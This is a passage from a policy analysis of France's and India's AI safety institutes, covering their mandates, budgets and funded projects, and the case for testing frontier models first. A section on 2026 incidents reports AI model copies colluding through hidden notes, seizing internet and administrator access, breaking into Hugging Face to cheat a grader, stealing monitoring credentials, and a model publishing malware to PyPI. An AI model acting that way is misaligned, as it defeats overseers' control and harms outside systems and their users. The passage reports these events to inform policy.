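The government's advisers put more weight on investment. In March 2024 the AI Commission, an expert group led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, delivered its report to President Macron. Bouverot later organized the Paris summit for him. The commission warned against being too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI and asked for about 5 billion euros a year for five years. It also called for a strong national system of AI governance, but as one part of a plan to make France competitive.

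In May 2024, eight months before INESIA was created, two of its future members, Inria and LNE, signed an agreement to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme. It was to be run through an evaluation centre that would do research, experiments and checks. According to LNE's notice about the agreement, *AI* (2024), the centre's methods were meant to help put the AI Act's obligations into practice and support France's international initiatives. Le Voyer said that by INESIA's launch, Inria had been discussing these topics with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for over a year and had had agreements with each of them for several years.

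In a November 2024 study of AI after ChatGPT, Parliament's scientific office said France should use the Paris summit to move international discussion away from an approach concerned only with risk. That position made it easier to argue for a French institute that also covered reliability and the ordinary uses of AI, rather than one devoted to catastrophic risk alone.

In December 2024 Guillaume Avrin, then the national coordinator for AI, wrote as though France already had an AI safety institute. Listing France's strengths in trustworthy AI in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT* (2024), a review of the national strategy, he wrote that France was the only EU member state in the Network and "thus" the only one to have such an institute. The government announced INESIA the following month. On this account, France joined the international group before it had a national body to justify its membership, which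 may help explain why the government was content to assemble INESIA from existing agencies.

Avrin's list also shows that French officials saw testing as an industry France could lead. He noted that France had won a place in all five of the EU's tenders for AI testing and experimentation facilities, and that it coordinated the only project preparing EU-level facilities to test compliance with the Act. If European companies have to pay for evaluations, a country with experienced laboratories could profit.

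### Trust as industrial policy

The economy ministry stated a commercial purpose when it announced INESIA. It said France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI "in order to support its development" and to frame its use in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information, quoted in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said the institute would help people "to use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. Canada's ministers had made almost the same argument two months earlier.

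The French government repeated this in *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a dossier on making France an AI power. It argued that the French had to "tame" AI through education, public debate in "AI cafés", and the involvement of workers and unions in regulation. It listed INESIA last, as a way to create trust.

The order of priorities is clear from the spending. The state put 1.1 billion euros into the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy, according to a Court of Auditors report available from Vie publique, a government information service. The auditors noted that the government launched this phase without a prior evaluation. France 2030, the state investment plan that also helps fund INESIA, reports 3.3 billion euros for AI across nearly 700 projects. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced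 a further 655 million euros and a chatbot for a million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026).

France has also continued to support French suppliers. According to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, two ministers signed a pact with the software and cybersecurity industries in September 2026 to speed up the state's use of "sovereign" products (those under national control). France had also defended its AI developers in the AI Act negotiations. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the large models on which other products depend, and proposed codes of conduct instead.

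Le Voyer's argument looks a little different given that France had wanted lighter duties for developers of large models, including the French company Mistral AI, and then built an institute that gives much of its attention to other kinds of system. No evidence connects the two decisions, and the obligations in Articles 8 to 15 would need test methods whatever France's position had been. Still, the DGE has the same difficulty as Canada's industry department, because it promotes domestic companies and also helps steer the body that may test their products. The SGDSN's presence offers some protection, since security officials have less reason to care about a company's sales.

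### Why "sécurité"

"Safety" can be translated into French as *sûreté* or *sécurité*. Engineers often use *sûreté* for protection against accidents, as in nuclear safety, and *sécurité* for protection against deliberate attack, as in computer security, although usage varies between industries. Institut Montaigne called the British and American bodies institutes of *sûreté*. The French government chose *sécurité* for INESIA's name and put *évaluation* before it.

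The word *sécurité* in INESIA's name suits a body that answers partly to the defence secretariat and includes the national cybersecurity agency. The launch announcement directly linked the institute to guaranteeing national security. France was not copying Britain, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name two weeks later. But the name is a poor guide to INESIA's scope, since it does not suggest work on, for example, the accuracy of recruitment software. *Sécurité* can also mean safety in everyday French, English versions of the announcement use both words, and Le Voyer insisted that the institute would not deal only with security.

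### What INESIA works on and what it costs

Inria's account of the launch outlines a work programme for INESIA that puts research first, followed by support for the regulator and tests that compare systems. The most concrete early project was a public leaderboard ranking language models by their performance in French. Inria planned it with the public computing organization GENCI, the AI platform Hugging Face, LNE and the national AI coordination team. One of its benchmarks was to include questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam.

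French companies and ministries could use this project to learn which model understands French best, and French developers could use it to show their strengths. It would reveal little about how dangerous a model is, since a model can do well in a philosophy examination and still give harmful advice. Among the early projects, ANSSI's guide to cyber risk came closer to what the British institute means by safety.

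The research programme took longer. On 22 September 2026 Inria announced 13.5 million euros to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The money comes from France 2030, and Inria runs the programme as the state's agency for digital research programmes. The programme, *Évaluation de l'IA*, has the same name as the one Inria and LNE were planning in May 2024, 28 months earlier. Its stated aim still covers both concerns of the original missions: reliability for all kinds of system and security for those becoming harder to understand.

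The sum is modest by the standards of French research. The national AI research programme received 73 million euros over six years, according to the French government's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). In June 2026, Inria and the government's investment office launched a 25 million euro programme on the environmental footprint of computing, according to the French government's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026). That is almost twice the sum for the evaluation programme, which is about 2 percent of the 655 million euros that Lecornu announced for AI the same month.

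These comparisons leave out part of INESIA's cost, because LNE's laboratories and ANSSI's engineers have their own budgets. INESIA also doesn't have to spend any of the 13.5 million euros on a headquarters. But the amount limits how many of the Act's obligations new research can cover, especially if the same scientists also study frontier models.

### Emotional dependence and sexual deepfakes

Although INESIA's scope is wide, the government relies mainly on the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council on AI and digital policy, for advice on how chatbots affect their users. In November 2026 the council's commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities published a report on these effects. Serena Villata, a computer scientist at CNRS, the national research centre, co-chaired the commission. Nearly half of the French population now regularly uses generative AI, according to the CNRS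 article *IA : tous vulnérables*.

The first chapter of the report covers emotional attachment to chatbots, the isolation that may follow, and online violence, including sexual deepfakes. The commission also examined AI toys, the habit of handing decisions to a machine, and chatbots that flatter their users. It paid particular attention to children. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique lists two professors of psychiatry, a neuropsychologist and several law professors among those who worked on the report.

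Few of these specialists would fit naturally into INESIA, whose members mostly know about computing and measurement. But keeping them separate has a drawback. A psychiatrist can explain why constant agreement might harm a lonely teenager, but someone also has to measure how often a given chatbot agrees, and LNE or Inria would be well placed to do it. The commission already had some links to Inria. Villata works at an Inria centre, and another participant, law professor Juliette Sénéchal, is a deputy to Inria's scientific director.

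The council also looks beyond present harms. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique published *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a short note on what AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws means for cybersecurity. The note described reactions to the model as ranging from panic to denial. INESIA and the council therefore differ more in method than in the risks they cover. INESIA's members test systems, while the council advises on policy.

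Political deepfakes fall to another body, the SGDSN, which coordinates the national strategy against information manipulation. It relies on VIGINUM, its service for detecting foreign digital interference, to analyse attacks. One INESIA member, PEReN, does work on synthetic content, as it has helped VIGINUM build detection tools.

The government also created Ariane by decree as the reference authority for the state's AI and digital systems. Ariane took over responsibilities from the directorate that ran digital policy across the ministries, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. It is concerned with the quality and cost of the state's own services and, despite its title, is not the evaluation authority that Institut Montaigne wanted.

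### Priorities without a staff

INESIA has no employees, so it may have trouble setting priorities. If it decided that recruitment tools were the most urgent problem, it would need LNE to give up laboratory time, Inria to find researchers and PEReN to assign analysts. Each has other work and other people to satisfy, and if one refused, INESIA would have no team of its own to do the work. Its programme would probably consist of what its four members already wanted to do.

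ANSSI's workload suggests that the competition for staff is real. By August 2026 the agency was in heavy demand to assess products and systems containing AI, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). It had issued a tender for an outside review of its approach to future evaluations. This is good practice, but it also means that ANSSI, a member of INESIA, was looking beyond its own staff for advice on how to evaluate AI nineteen months after INESIA's launch.

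Defenders of the arrangement can reply that priorities come from INESIA's supervisors, the SGDSN and the DGE. These two have real influence over half of its members, since ANSSI is part of the SGDSN and PEReN is attached to the DGE. Le Voyer argued that the institute would let the four members work together under "a common strategy". The members also had laboratories and experienced staff, so they could begin at once, while a new agency would have spent its first year recruiting.

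The reply is persuasive about capacity but weaker on priorities, because the SGDSN and the DGE want different things from AI and INESIA has no director with a budget who could choose between them. Inria's 13.5 million euros could settle some of these choices in practice, since researchers tend to work on what they have funds for. INESIA's scientific priorities would then depend heavily on Inria, which favours the broad programme that Le Voyer described.

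## India's choice: safety defined by Indian conditions

Unlike France, which started from a European law, India had no AI law to start from, so its government defined the Indian institute's work by the country's data, its society and the tools its own engineers could build.

### Protection from "any harm"

IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, published the fullest version of the mandate in its May 2025 call for partners. The call made the institute responsible for safe, secure, inclusive and trustworthy AI in India, "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI". The institute is to do this with technical tools, guidelines and standards that fit India's own challenges and opportunities.

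The call lists four tasks for the institute: promoting research on Indian-made tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; writing frameworks and codes of practice for India; training the people who need to know about AI risks; and preparing the country for next-generation systems.

"Any harm" is about as wide as a mandate can be. A cloned voice, a biased medical scan and a cyberattack by someone using a foreign model would all qualify if they hurt people in India. The emphasis on work that is both "India-specific" and "indigenous" narrows the mandate, and the two terms mean different things. A fake-video detector built by engineers in Jodhpur is indigenous, but it may do much the same job in Ottawa. A test of whether a hiring tool rejects people because of their caste is India-specific, whoever writes it.

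### The consultations of late 2024

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology began consulting on the institute in October 2024. According to its written reply to Derek O'Brien, it invited people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies to discuss the institute's scope and how it would operate. The reply does not include their conclusions. According to an article by the law firm Ikigai Law on Mondaq, the consultation stressed safety at the design stage, international partnerships and the need to bring existing Indian efforts together.

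Ikigai Law hosted a separate, private roundtable of more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities, civil society and think tanks. By the firm's account, they agreed that the institute should support regulators with research and advice on testing but should have no regulatory or enforcement powers.

Ikigai Law advises technology businesses, which stand to benefit from an institute without powers, so its account needs some caution. But the idea had support elsewhere. Jameela Sahiba (2024), who works on AI at The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, argued in *India's AI Safety Institute* that the institute should advise policymakers and companies as well as test systems and set standards.

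Participants in the roundtable agreed less on structure. Several wanted a central office with regional and sectoral partners, some discussed a consortium of universities, companies and government, and others preferred a decentralized arrangement. Participants also looked abroad for methods, with some admiring the scientific testing at NIST in the United States and others pointing to Singapore's work on specific harms in specific sectors.

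Participants thought India had to join the Network quickly or lose its chance to shape international standards. Some also warned against copying Western ideas of safety without adapting them. The government followed the advice about structure and adaptation, but India is still not a member of the Network.

### The argument from Indian conditions

Supporters of the Indian approach believe that the harm an AI system does depends on who uses it and for what. Sahiba called safety a "socio-technical challenge" and wanted the institute to look for harms within India's social, linguistic and cultural context. She proposed that it work application by application, in sectors such as health care, finance and logistics.

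Language is the most obvious difference. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and people speak many more. The government is building Bhashini, a translation service meant to let people use the internet by voice in their own languages, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. If Bhashini succeeds, people who read little or have rarely used a computer will rely on spoken answers that they cannot easily check. A developer who has tested a system only on confident English speakers will know little about how well it works for these users.

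Training data are another concern, because a diagnostic tool trained on data from patients in Boston may do worse in Raipur, and one trained on data from a private hospital in Delhi may do worse in a village clinic. Ikigai Law's participants asked for benchmarks that deal with bias, unrepresentative data and use in several languages.

Gender, income and caste affect who appears in an AI system's data and who suffers from its mistakes. The press office's summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* singles out marginalised communities in its fairness principle and adds women and children in its section on risk. It does not mention caste, which is strange because caste is one of the main grounds for discrimination in India, and both software and employers can infer it from a surname. A bias test written for the United States would probably check for race and sex but not caste.

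The Indian state also uses AI on a very large scale. Assam's state government records school attendance with an app called Shiksha Setu, and the parliamentary committee reports that the system identified and removed 400,000 "ghost students", children who existed only on paper. The committee presents this as a success that saved money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks, and does not report any wrongful removals. But a system like this could remove a real child by mistake, an error that no test of a frontier model in London would find. The child could lose a daily meal, and the parents might not know whom to ask about it.

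This is a good reason for India to study problems that other institutes are likely to neglect. It is a weaker reason to leave the study of frontier models to others, since Indians use foreign models too and criminals can use them against Indian banks. Like Canada's argument about trust, the argument can justify many projects but gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Who chooses the research

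IndiaAI's call describes how the hub-and-spoke institute and its partners decide what each partner will work on. Each applicant says which areas it could support. The institute then divides the work among the partners it has selected, according to their expertise and what they offered to do. It can change each partner's share as needs change.

On paper, this gives the hub more control than CIFAR has over Canada's grants, where scientists propose their own projects, or than anyone has over INESIA, whose members have other work to do. But the hub can only assign work to people who have the skills and are willing to do it. If no partner has expertise in biological weapons, the hub can't assign that work unless it hires its own specialists.

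Universities, government agencies, start-ups, trusts and companies could all apply to be partners, though each could submit only one proposal. Sahiba had wanted this variety, including civil society groups, so that the institute would hear from more than engineers. Letting companies apply also means that one could help design the tests for its own products, and the call does not explain how the institute would handle that.

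So far the Mission has chosen research by a simpler method, in which its officials publish a list of themes, applicants propose projects, and experts select the winners. Researchers therefore choose the specific problems they study, within the themes that officials have decided to fund.

### The thirteen projects

The Mission has funded two rounds of projects. It selected the first eight in 2024 from more than 2,000 proposals, according to News On AIR (2024), the news service of India's public radio. It invited proposals for the second round in December 2024, seven weeks before the minister announced the institute, and received more than 400. It announced five winners ten months later, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

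The table combines that list with the earlier one from the Press Information Bureau. Most of the winners are public technical institutes (the IITs, IIITs and NITs). DIAT is a defence institute, and TEC is the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre.

| Round | Topic | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make open-source generative models forget chosen material with little loss of performance |
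| 1 | Bias | IIT Roorkee | Use synthetic data and changes in training to reduce bias |
| 1 | Bias | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| 1 | Privacy | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Analyse people's activity in crowds for security, with explainable results and some protection of privacy |
| 1 | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Train models across separate datasets, even when someone attacks the process |
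| 1 | Bias | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Certify the fairness of AI systems in three steps |
| 1 | Auditing | Civic Data Labs | Give citizens a part in auditing automated decisions |
| 1 | Auditing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Fill gaps in governance tests for language models in use |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Detect deepfakes with several cooperating AI agents |
| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | Detect fake audio and video, and forged signatures |
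| 2 | Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Detect cloned voices in real time |
| 2 | Bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Measure gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| 2 | Security testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Attack generative AI systems to find their weaknesses |

Four of the thirteen projects concern bias, three deepfakes, two privacy, two auditing and one security testing. The unlearning project could also count as privacy, since the method can remove personal data from a model. The crowd-analysis project is a doubtful fit for privacy because its main purpose is surveillance, and officials filed it under explainable AI.

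None of the thirteen projects is mainly about AI systems that escape human oversight, the subject of about half of Canada's grants. Anvil, the security project, comes closest to the work of the British and American institutes. It is a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system, with permission, to find its flaws before criminals do.

The programme shifted towards deepfakes between the rounds, from no projects in the first to three out of five in the second. IndiaAI also advertised watermarking and risk assessment as second-round themes, but neither appears among the winning topics. It is unclear from the announcement whether the proposals on those subjects were weak or the selection committee cared more about detection.

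The official project descriptions contain little about Indian conditions. None mentions an Indian language or caste, although the government had promised research that reflected the country's linguistic and social diversity. The fairness certificate is for "the Indian context", and the agriculture project deals with gender bias, which matters a great deal in a country with so many women farmers. A chatbot that assumes every farmer is a man might, for example, recommend a loan that requires land in the farmer's own name, which many women do not have. Most of the other projects are home-grown but not specific to India, and would make equal sense in France.

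Researchers may still adapt their projects to Indian conditions as they work. IIT Kharagpur's detector would be of limited use in India if it recognized cloned voices only in English. But neither the projects' titles nor their aims require such adaptation, and the government could have made language a theme if it had wanted research on it.

### Two thousandths of the Mission's budget

The government approved 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds the projects and houses the institute, receives 20.46 crore (about 205 million), or about 0.2 percent of the total, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), another reply to parliament.

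| Part of the Mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian-built models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safety. At early 2025 exchange rates, the safety pillar's five-year budget was worth roughly C$3.4 million, about a fifteenth of Canada's initial five-year budget for its institute. Research costs less in India, but not by enough to make up the difference.

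The ministry fixed the pillar's budget of 20.46 crore before it planned an institute. Divided equally among the thirteen projects, this would give each under 1.6 crore and leave nothing for a central office. The parliamentary committee's report of March 2026, fourteen months after the institute was announced, gives the same figure, although the ministry may have supplied it earlier. Partners can also use their own laboratories and the Mission's subsidized computing, so the total effort is somewhat larger than the budget. Still, this money would not pay for much frontier testing, even if the institute's mandate allowed it.

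### No named head, staff or tests

The official confusion over whether the institute exists dates from its first months. At the January 2025 launch, officials wrote that it "will be set up". The call for partners four months later described it as established, as did a written reply to parliament that summer, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*.

The launch announcement names the minister, his deputy and three of the senior officials who attended, but no director for the institute. O'Brien had asked in December 2024 whether the government had decided how to choose the institute's members, and the reply did not answer that question either. The contact for the 2025 call was a ministry mailbox whose address refers to a fellow and to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The government's October 2025 press release about the second round of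 projects did not mention the institute and credited the choice of projects to IndiaAI and a "multi-stakeholder committee".

None of these documents gives staff numbers or reports a test of an AI model, and neither does the press office's February 2026 summary of the governance guidelines. The call for partners closed on 9 July 2025, after a one-month extension, but the later documents do not name the partners chosen. The official documents show that India has a mandate, a small budget and thirteen projects, but they do not show that anyone works full-time for the institute.

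In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", according to Business Standard. IIT Jodhpur has a part in two of the thirteen projects. Benchmarks are part of the first task in the institute's mandate. The agriculture project is supposed to produce one, but only for one kind of bias in one sector.

### Tools in place of rules

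The government was reluctant to regulate AI well before it planned an institute. In 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told parliament that the government had no intention of regulating AI, according to Editorji's *Indian Government prioritises responsible AI practices over regulation*. The government wanted India to build its own AI instead. When Vaishnaw announced the institute, he also announced access to more than 18,000 graphics processors and a call for proposals to develop Indian foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend.

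The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released on 5 November 2025, turned this preference into policy. The drafting committee based them on seven principles, or "sutras". Under one of these, "innovation over restraint", India should choose responsible innovation over caution, other things being equal. The committee believed that existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and crime, could deal with many of the risks. It advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

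The committee also advised regulators, when using policy to reduce risks, to prioritise those that involve "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". Neither the Canadian nor the French mandate ranks its risks this clearly. However, the advice is for regulators, not the institute, and a serious cyberattack would also threaten life and livelihood. The committee listed loss of control over AI as a risk too, and recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

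Under the guidelines, an AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across government, and a committee of experts would advise it. The institute would do the technical work. It would carry out research, draft standards, develop benchmarks and testing methods, work with foreign and international bodies, and guide regulators and industry. The committee asked the government to give the institute "adequate resources", which suggests it did not think 20.46 crore was enough.

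The institute matters to this policy because officials want engineers to build legal requirements into the technology itself, an approach they call "techno-legal". For example, the government encourages companies to use software that keeps personal data private, instead of relying only on inspectors to check that they protect it. The committee recommended privacy tools, machine unlearning, algorithmic auditing and automated bias detection, all of which the Mission's first round of projects had covered a year earlier. The institute's research is therefore meant to reduce the need for new law.

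India's voluntary approach can work when a company has its own reasons to use a safety tool. A hospital does not want wrong diagnoses, and a bank does not want to lose money to a cloned voice. The approach is less promising when the harm falls on others. A lender whose software rejects too many poor applicants may never notice a loss, and it has little reason to install an auditing tool that would reveal the problem. The press office acknowledges in its summary that India's voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that firms need "meaningful pressure" to comply.

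India also has a conflict of interest like the ones in Canada and France. The IndiaAI Mission pays for Indian models, helps Indian start-ups and runs the programme that is supposed to examine AI for harm. If the institute found that a model built with the Mission's money was unsafe in Tamil or Bengali, it would be reporting a failure by its parent body.

### From "no reason to slow down" to a delayed paper

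As late as 19 December 2025, the government told parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It kept its general approach when calls abroad to pause AI development grew the following autumn. On 21 September 2026, IT ministry officials said India saw no reason to slow down, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). They said the calls were mostly about frontier models, while much of India's work was on applications for its own people. They added that the government was concerned about safety and that the duty to report incidents already existed.

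The officials' distinction is reasonable as far as development goes, because a pause on the largest models would not directly stop an Indian company from building a crop-advice service. But the distinction is about who builds frontier models, and it leaves out the people those models could harm. The officials were answering questions about AI agents that had recently acted beyond their instructions, and an agent in another country can attack an Indian computer.

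Pressure for rules also grew within India. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that industry experts wanted a safety framework distinct from the American and European models, combining voluntary and binding measures to address deepfakes and cyberattacks.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said it would focus on safety, and he spoke longest about deepfakes, which he thought dangerous because "people believe them", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He wanted industry to take the main responsibility for the risks and insisted that legislation alone could not govern AI. The paper was to be the foundation of India's techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Vaishnaw had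 so far kept most of the existing policy and added regulation to it.

He went further on 23 October, when he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now justified a law. He did not explain what had changed his mind. He also promised that consultations would begin in the coming weeks, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language daily.

Vaishnaw also called on the countries with the three or four strongest AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He probably meant to include India, since his ministry had told parliament in 2024 that a Stanford ranking placed it in the top four. Two weeks earlier, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission had objected to the United States and China settling international safety rules alone. He also wanted India to have a say, but as a leader of the global South.

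The consultation paper on India's rules did not appear that month. It was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This was a change from September, when officials had treated frontier models as mainly other countries' business.

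## The case for putting frontier testing first

In all three countries, some people want the government to concentrate on testing the most capable models. Few of them want an institute to stop working on bias or deepfakes, and several were writing about national policy in general. Together, their arguments make a strong case for testing frontier models first. In India, that would require a very different programme from the thirteen projects the IndiaAI Mission has funded.

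### Harm from models built elsewhere

A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build frontier models, but a serious cyberattack or an engineered disease could hurt people anywhere. Ajay Kumar made this argument in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026). He worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and about leaving two countries to decide how fast to build it. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) quoted the Mumbai lawyer Prashant Mali, who said that India may not be building frontier models yet, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". Indian officials drew a distinction a day later between frontier models and India's applications, but this does not address Mali's point.

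Kumar also thought that laws like the EU's AI Act regulate systems mainly by how people use them and give too little weight to what the systems could become able to do. His example was a customer-service system that gradually learns to find and correct errors in a company's operations on its own. A regulator who classified the system by its original use would miss the change. Kumar suggested that India set capability thresholds. A model that crossed one would need stricter testing and oversight before deployment, much as laboratories need stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. To measure whether models have crossed these thresholds, he wanted the IndiaAI Mission to invest in adversarial testing, model evaluation and the study of how models work inside.

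In Canada, Yoshua Bengio has argued for years that governments should prepare for powerful AI systems that people cannot control. In June 2026 he opened a discussion of the second International AI Safety Report at the British High Commission in Ottawa. He said that Canada had a lot to lose if others used advanced AI unsafely or maliciously, or "simply to dominate us economically". The other participants, who spoke on condition of anonymity, wanted "middle powers" to create an authority over AI companies independent of the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). Middle powers are countries with some influence but far less than either of those two.

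The Canadian government has since moved in this direction. BNN Bloomberg reported that in September 2026 Evan Solomon proposed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Carney also signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations that month.

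The French version of the argument predates INESIA. Institut Montaigne proposed an authority that would have started with the most advanced AI, whereas INESIA's broad scope is closer to the view of the government's 2024 AI Commission. A supporter of the think tank's approach could object that Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act apply to products that companies sell for listed high-risk uses. Those articles do not cover a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital, however well INESIA measures compliance with them.

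### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the case. Models entered real outside systems while their developers were only testing them, so loss of control was no longer just a prediction by researchers.

The most serious incident, described in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), involved an unreleased OpenAI model. During a training run, copies of the model found that they could leave notes for each other on an internal server. They gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the copies crashed the server.

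OpenAI later tested the model on nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved before. Roughly 1,200 agents took part and sent each other over 70,000 messages. Within about five days, a group of some 700 had broken into Hugging Face's systems to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Some days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, along with the credentials for the tool meant to monitor its security. OpenAI took about two months to get a full picture, and it needed Hugging Face's disclosure to do so.

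Anthropic also disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach the open internet, where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Ravindran and Joshi approved of India's guidelines but thought the country still lacked experts whose full-time job is to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems. They also wanted tiered rules on access and mandatory reporting of incidents, though the IT ministry said such reporting was already mandatory.

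The incidents are better evidence for inspecting AI companies than for testing their finished models from abroad. A team in New Delhi with access to a finished model would not have seen what its copies did during training. The incidents also show that this kind of testing is risky. To measure the full extent of a model's abilities, testers have to switch off some of its safeguards, and a small institute would then have to contain the model better than OpenAI did.

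### Leaving fraud and discrimination to others

People who want frontier testing first can also point out that existing institutions already help many victims of ordinary AI. Police investigate fraud, financial regulators supervise banks, and courts hear discrimination claims. The three governments already deal with some of these harms outside their institutes. Canada is legislating separately on sexual deepfakes, France relies on VIGINUM to analyse foreign disinformation, and India's guidelines leave enforcement to sector regulators. But an ordinary police force or bank regulator cannot find out whether a new model could hack a bank without human help. An institute with only a few skilled testers may add the most by working on the danger that other agencies are least able to study.

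Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, proposed a similar division in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). He would leave lower-risk applications under voluntary standards and put high-risk and frontier systems under an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Padmanabhuni describes himself as a testing specialist, so he has a professional interest in more testing, but he is right that an industry body without such powers cannot hold its members to account.

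A legal power to punish discrimination does not give an agency a way to measure it, which weakens this argument. Before a court can act against a lender whose software rejects too many women, someone has to show that it does. Few judges or bank inspectors could test the software themselves, so they would probably ask for technical help, and a safety institute is an obvious place to ask. Padmanabhuni himself wanted tests of foreign models to cover Indian accents, caste, religion and gender. Such tests are hard to separate from the work on discrimination that he would leave to others.

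### When Washington decides

The argument about dependence became more concrete in June 2026, when the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Lalitagauri Kulkarni wrote in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) that more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions had regained access less than two weeks later.

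Fable 5 became available in India again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Indian officials concluded that relying on foreign firms for technology central to national cybersecurity was risky, according to Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). They began shifting effort from securing access to one foreign model towards building India's own ability to evaluate, deploy and secure AI systems.

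Kulkarni reached a similar conclusion by considering the financial system. The Reserve Bank of India had just identified AI as a new operational risk, and frontier models can make it faster and cheaper to find weaknesses in software. Kulkarni wanted India to build institutions that could assess such models and decide when they were safe enough for Indian conditions. This case for frontier testing is consistent with the government's emphasis on local conditions.

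The European Commission had the same worry. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies develop frontier cyber capabilities mainly outside the EU, and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use them. France has Mistral but still depends on American companies for models like Mythos.

The export controls also limit what the proposed remedy could achieve. India could hire highly skilled evaluators, but they could not test the model if the US government denied them access to it.

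### What leverage would they have?

Critics of a frontier-first approach reply that a country without frontier developers has little influence over what those developers do. An adviser at the Ottawa event admitted that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The United States can stop the release of a model. The adviser saw Canada's weakness as the reason to build a coalition, which would have more influence than Canada alone. But a coalition takes years to build, and another policymaker might reasonably prefer to spend the money where the government already has power.

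Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, came close to this second view. He called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He wanted voluntary rules for models and binding ones for their use in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider once an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or a system deployed in India caused systemic harm. Indian regulators could enforce the binding rules in his plan, but the plan would do little about an attacker abroad who uses a model that no Indian company has deployed. One of his two conditions for reconsidering would also be met only after harm had happened.

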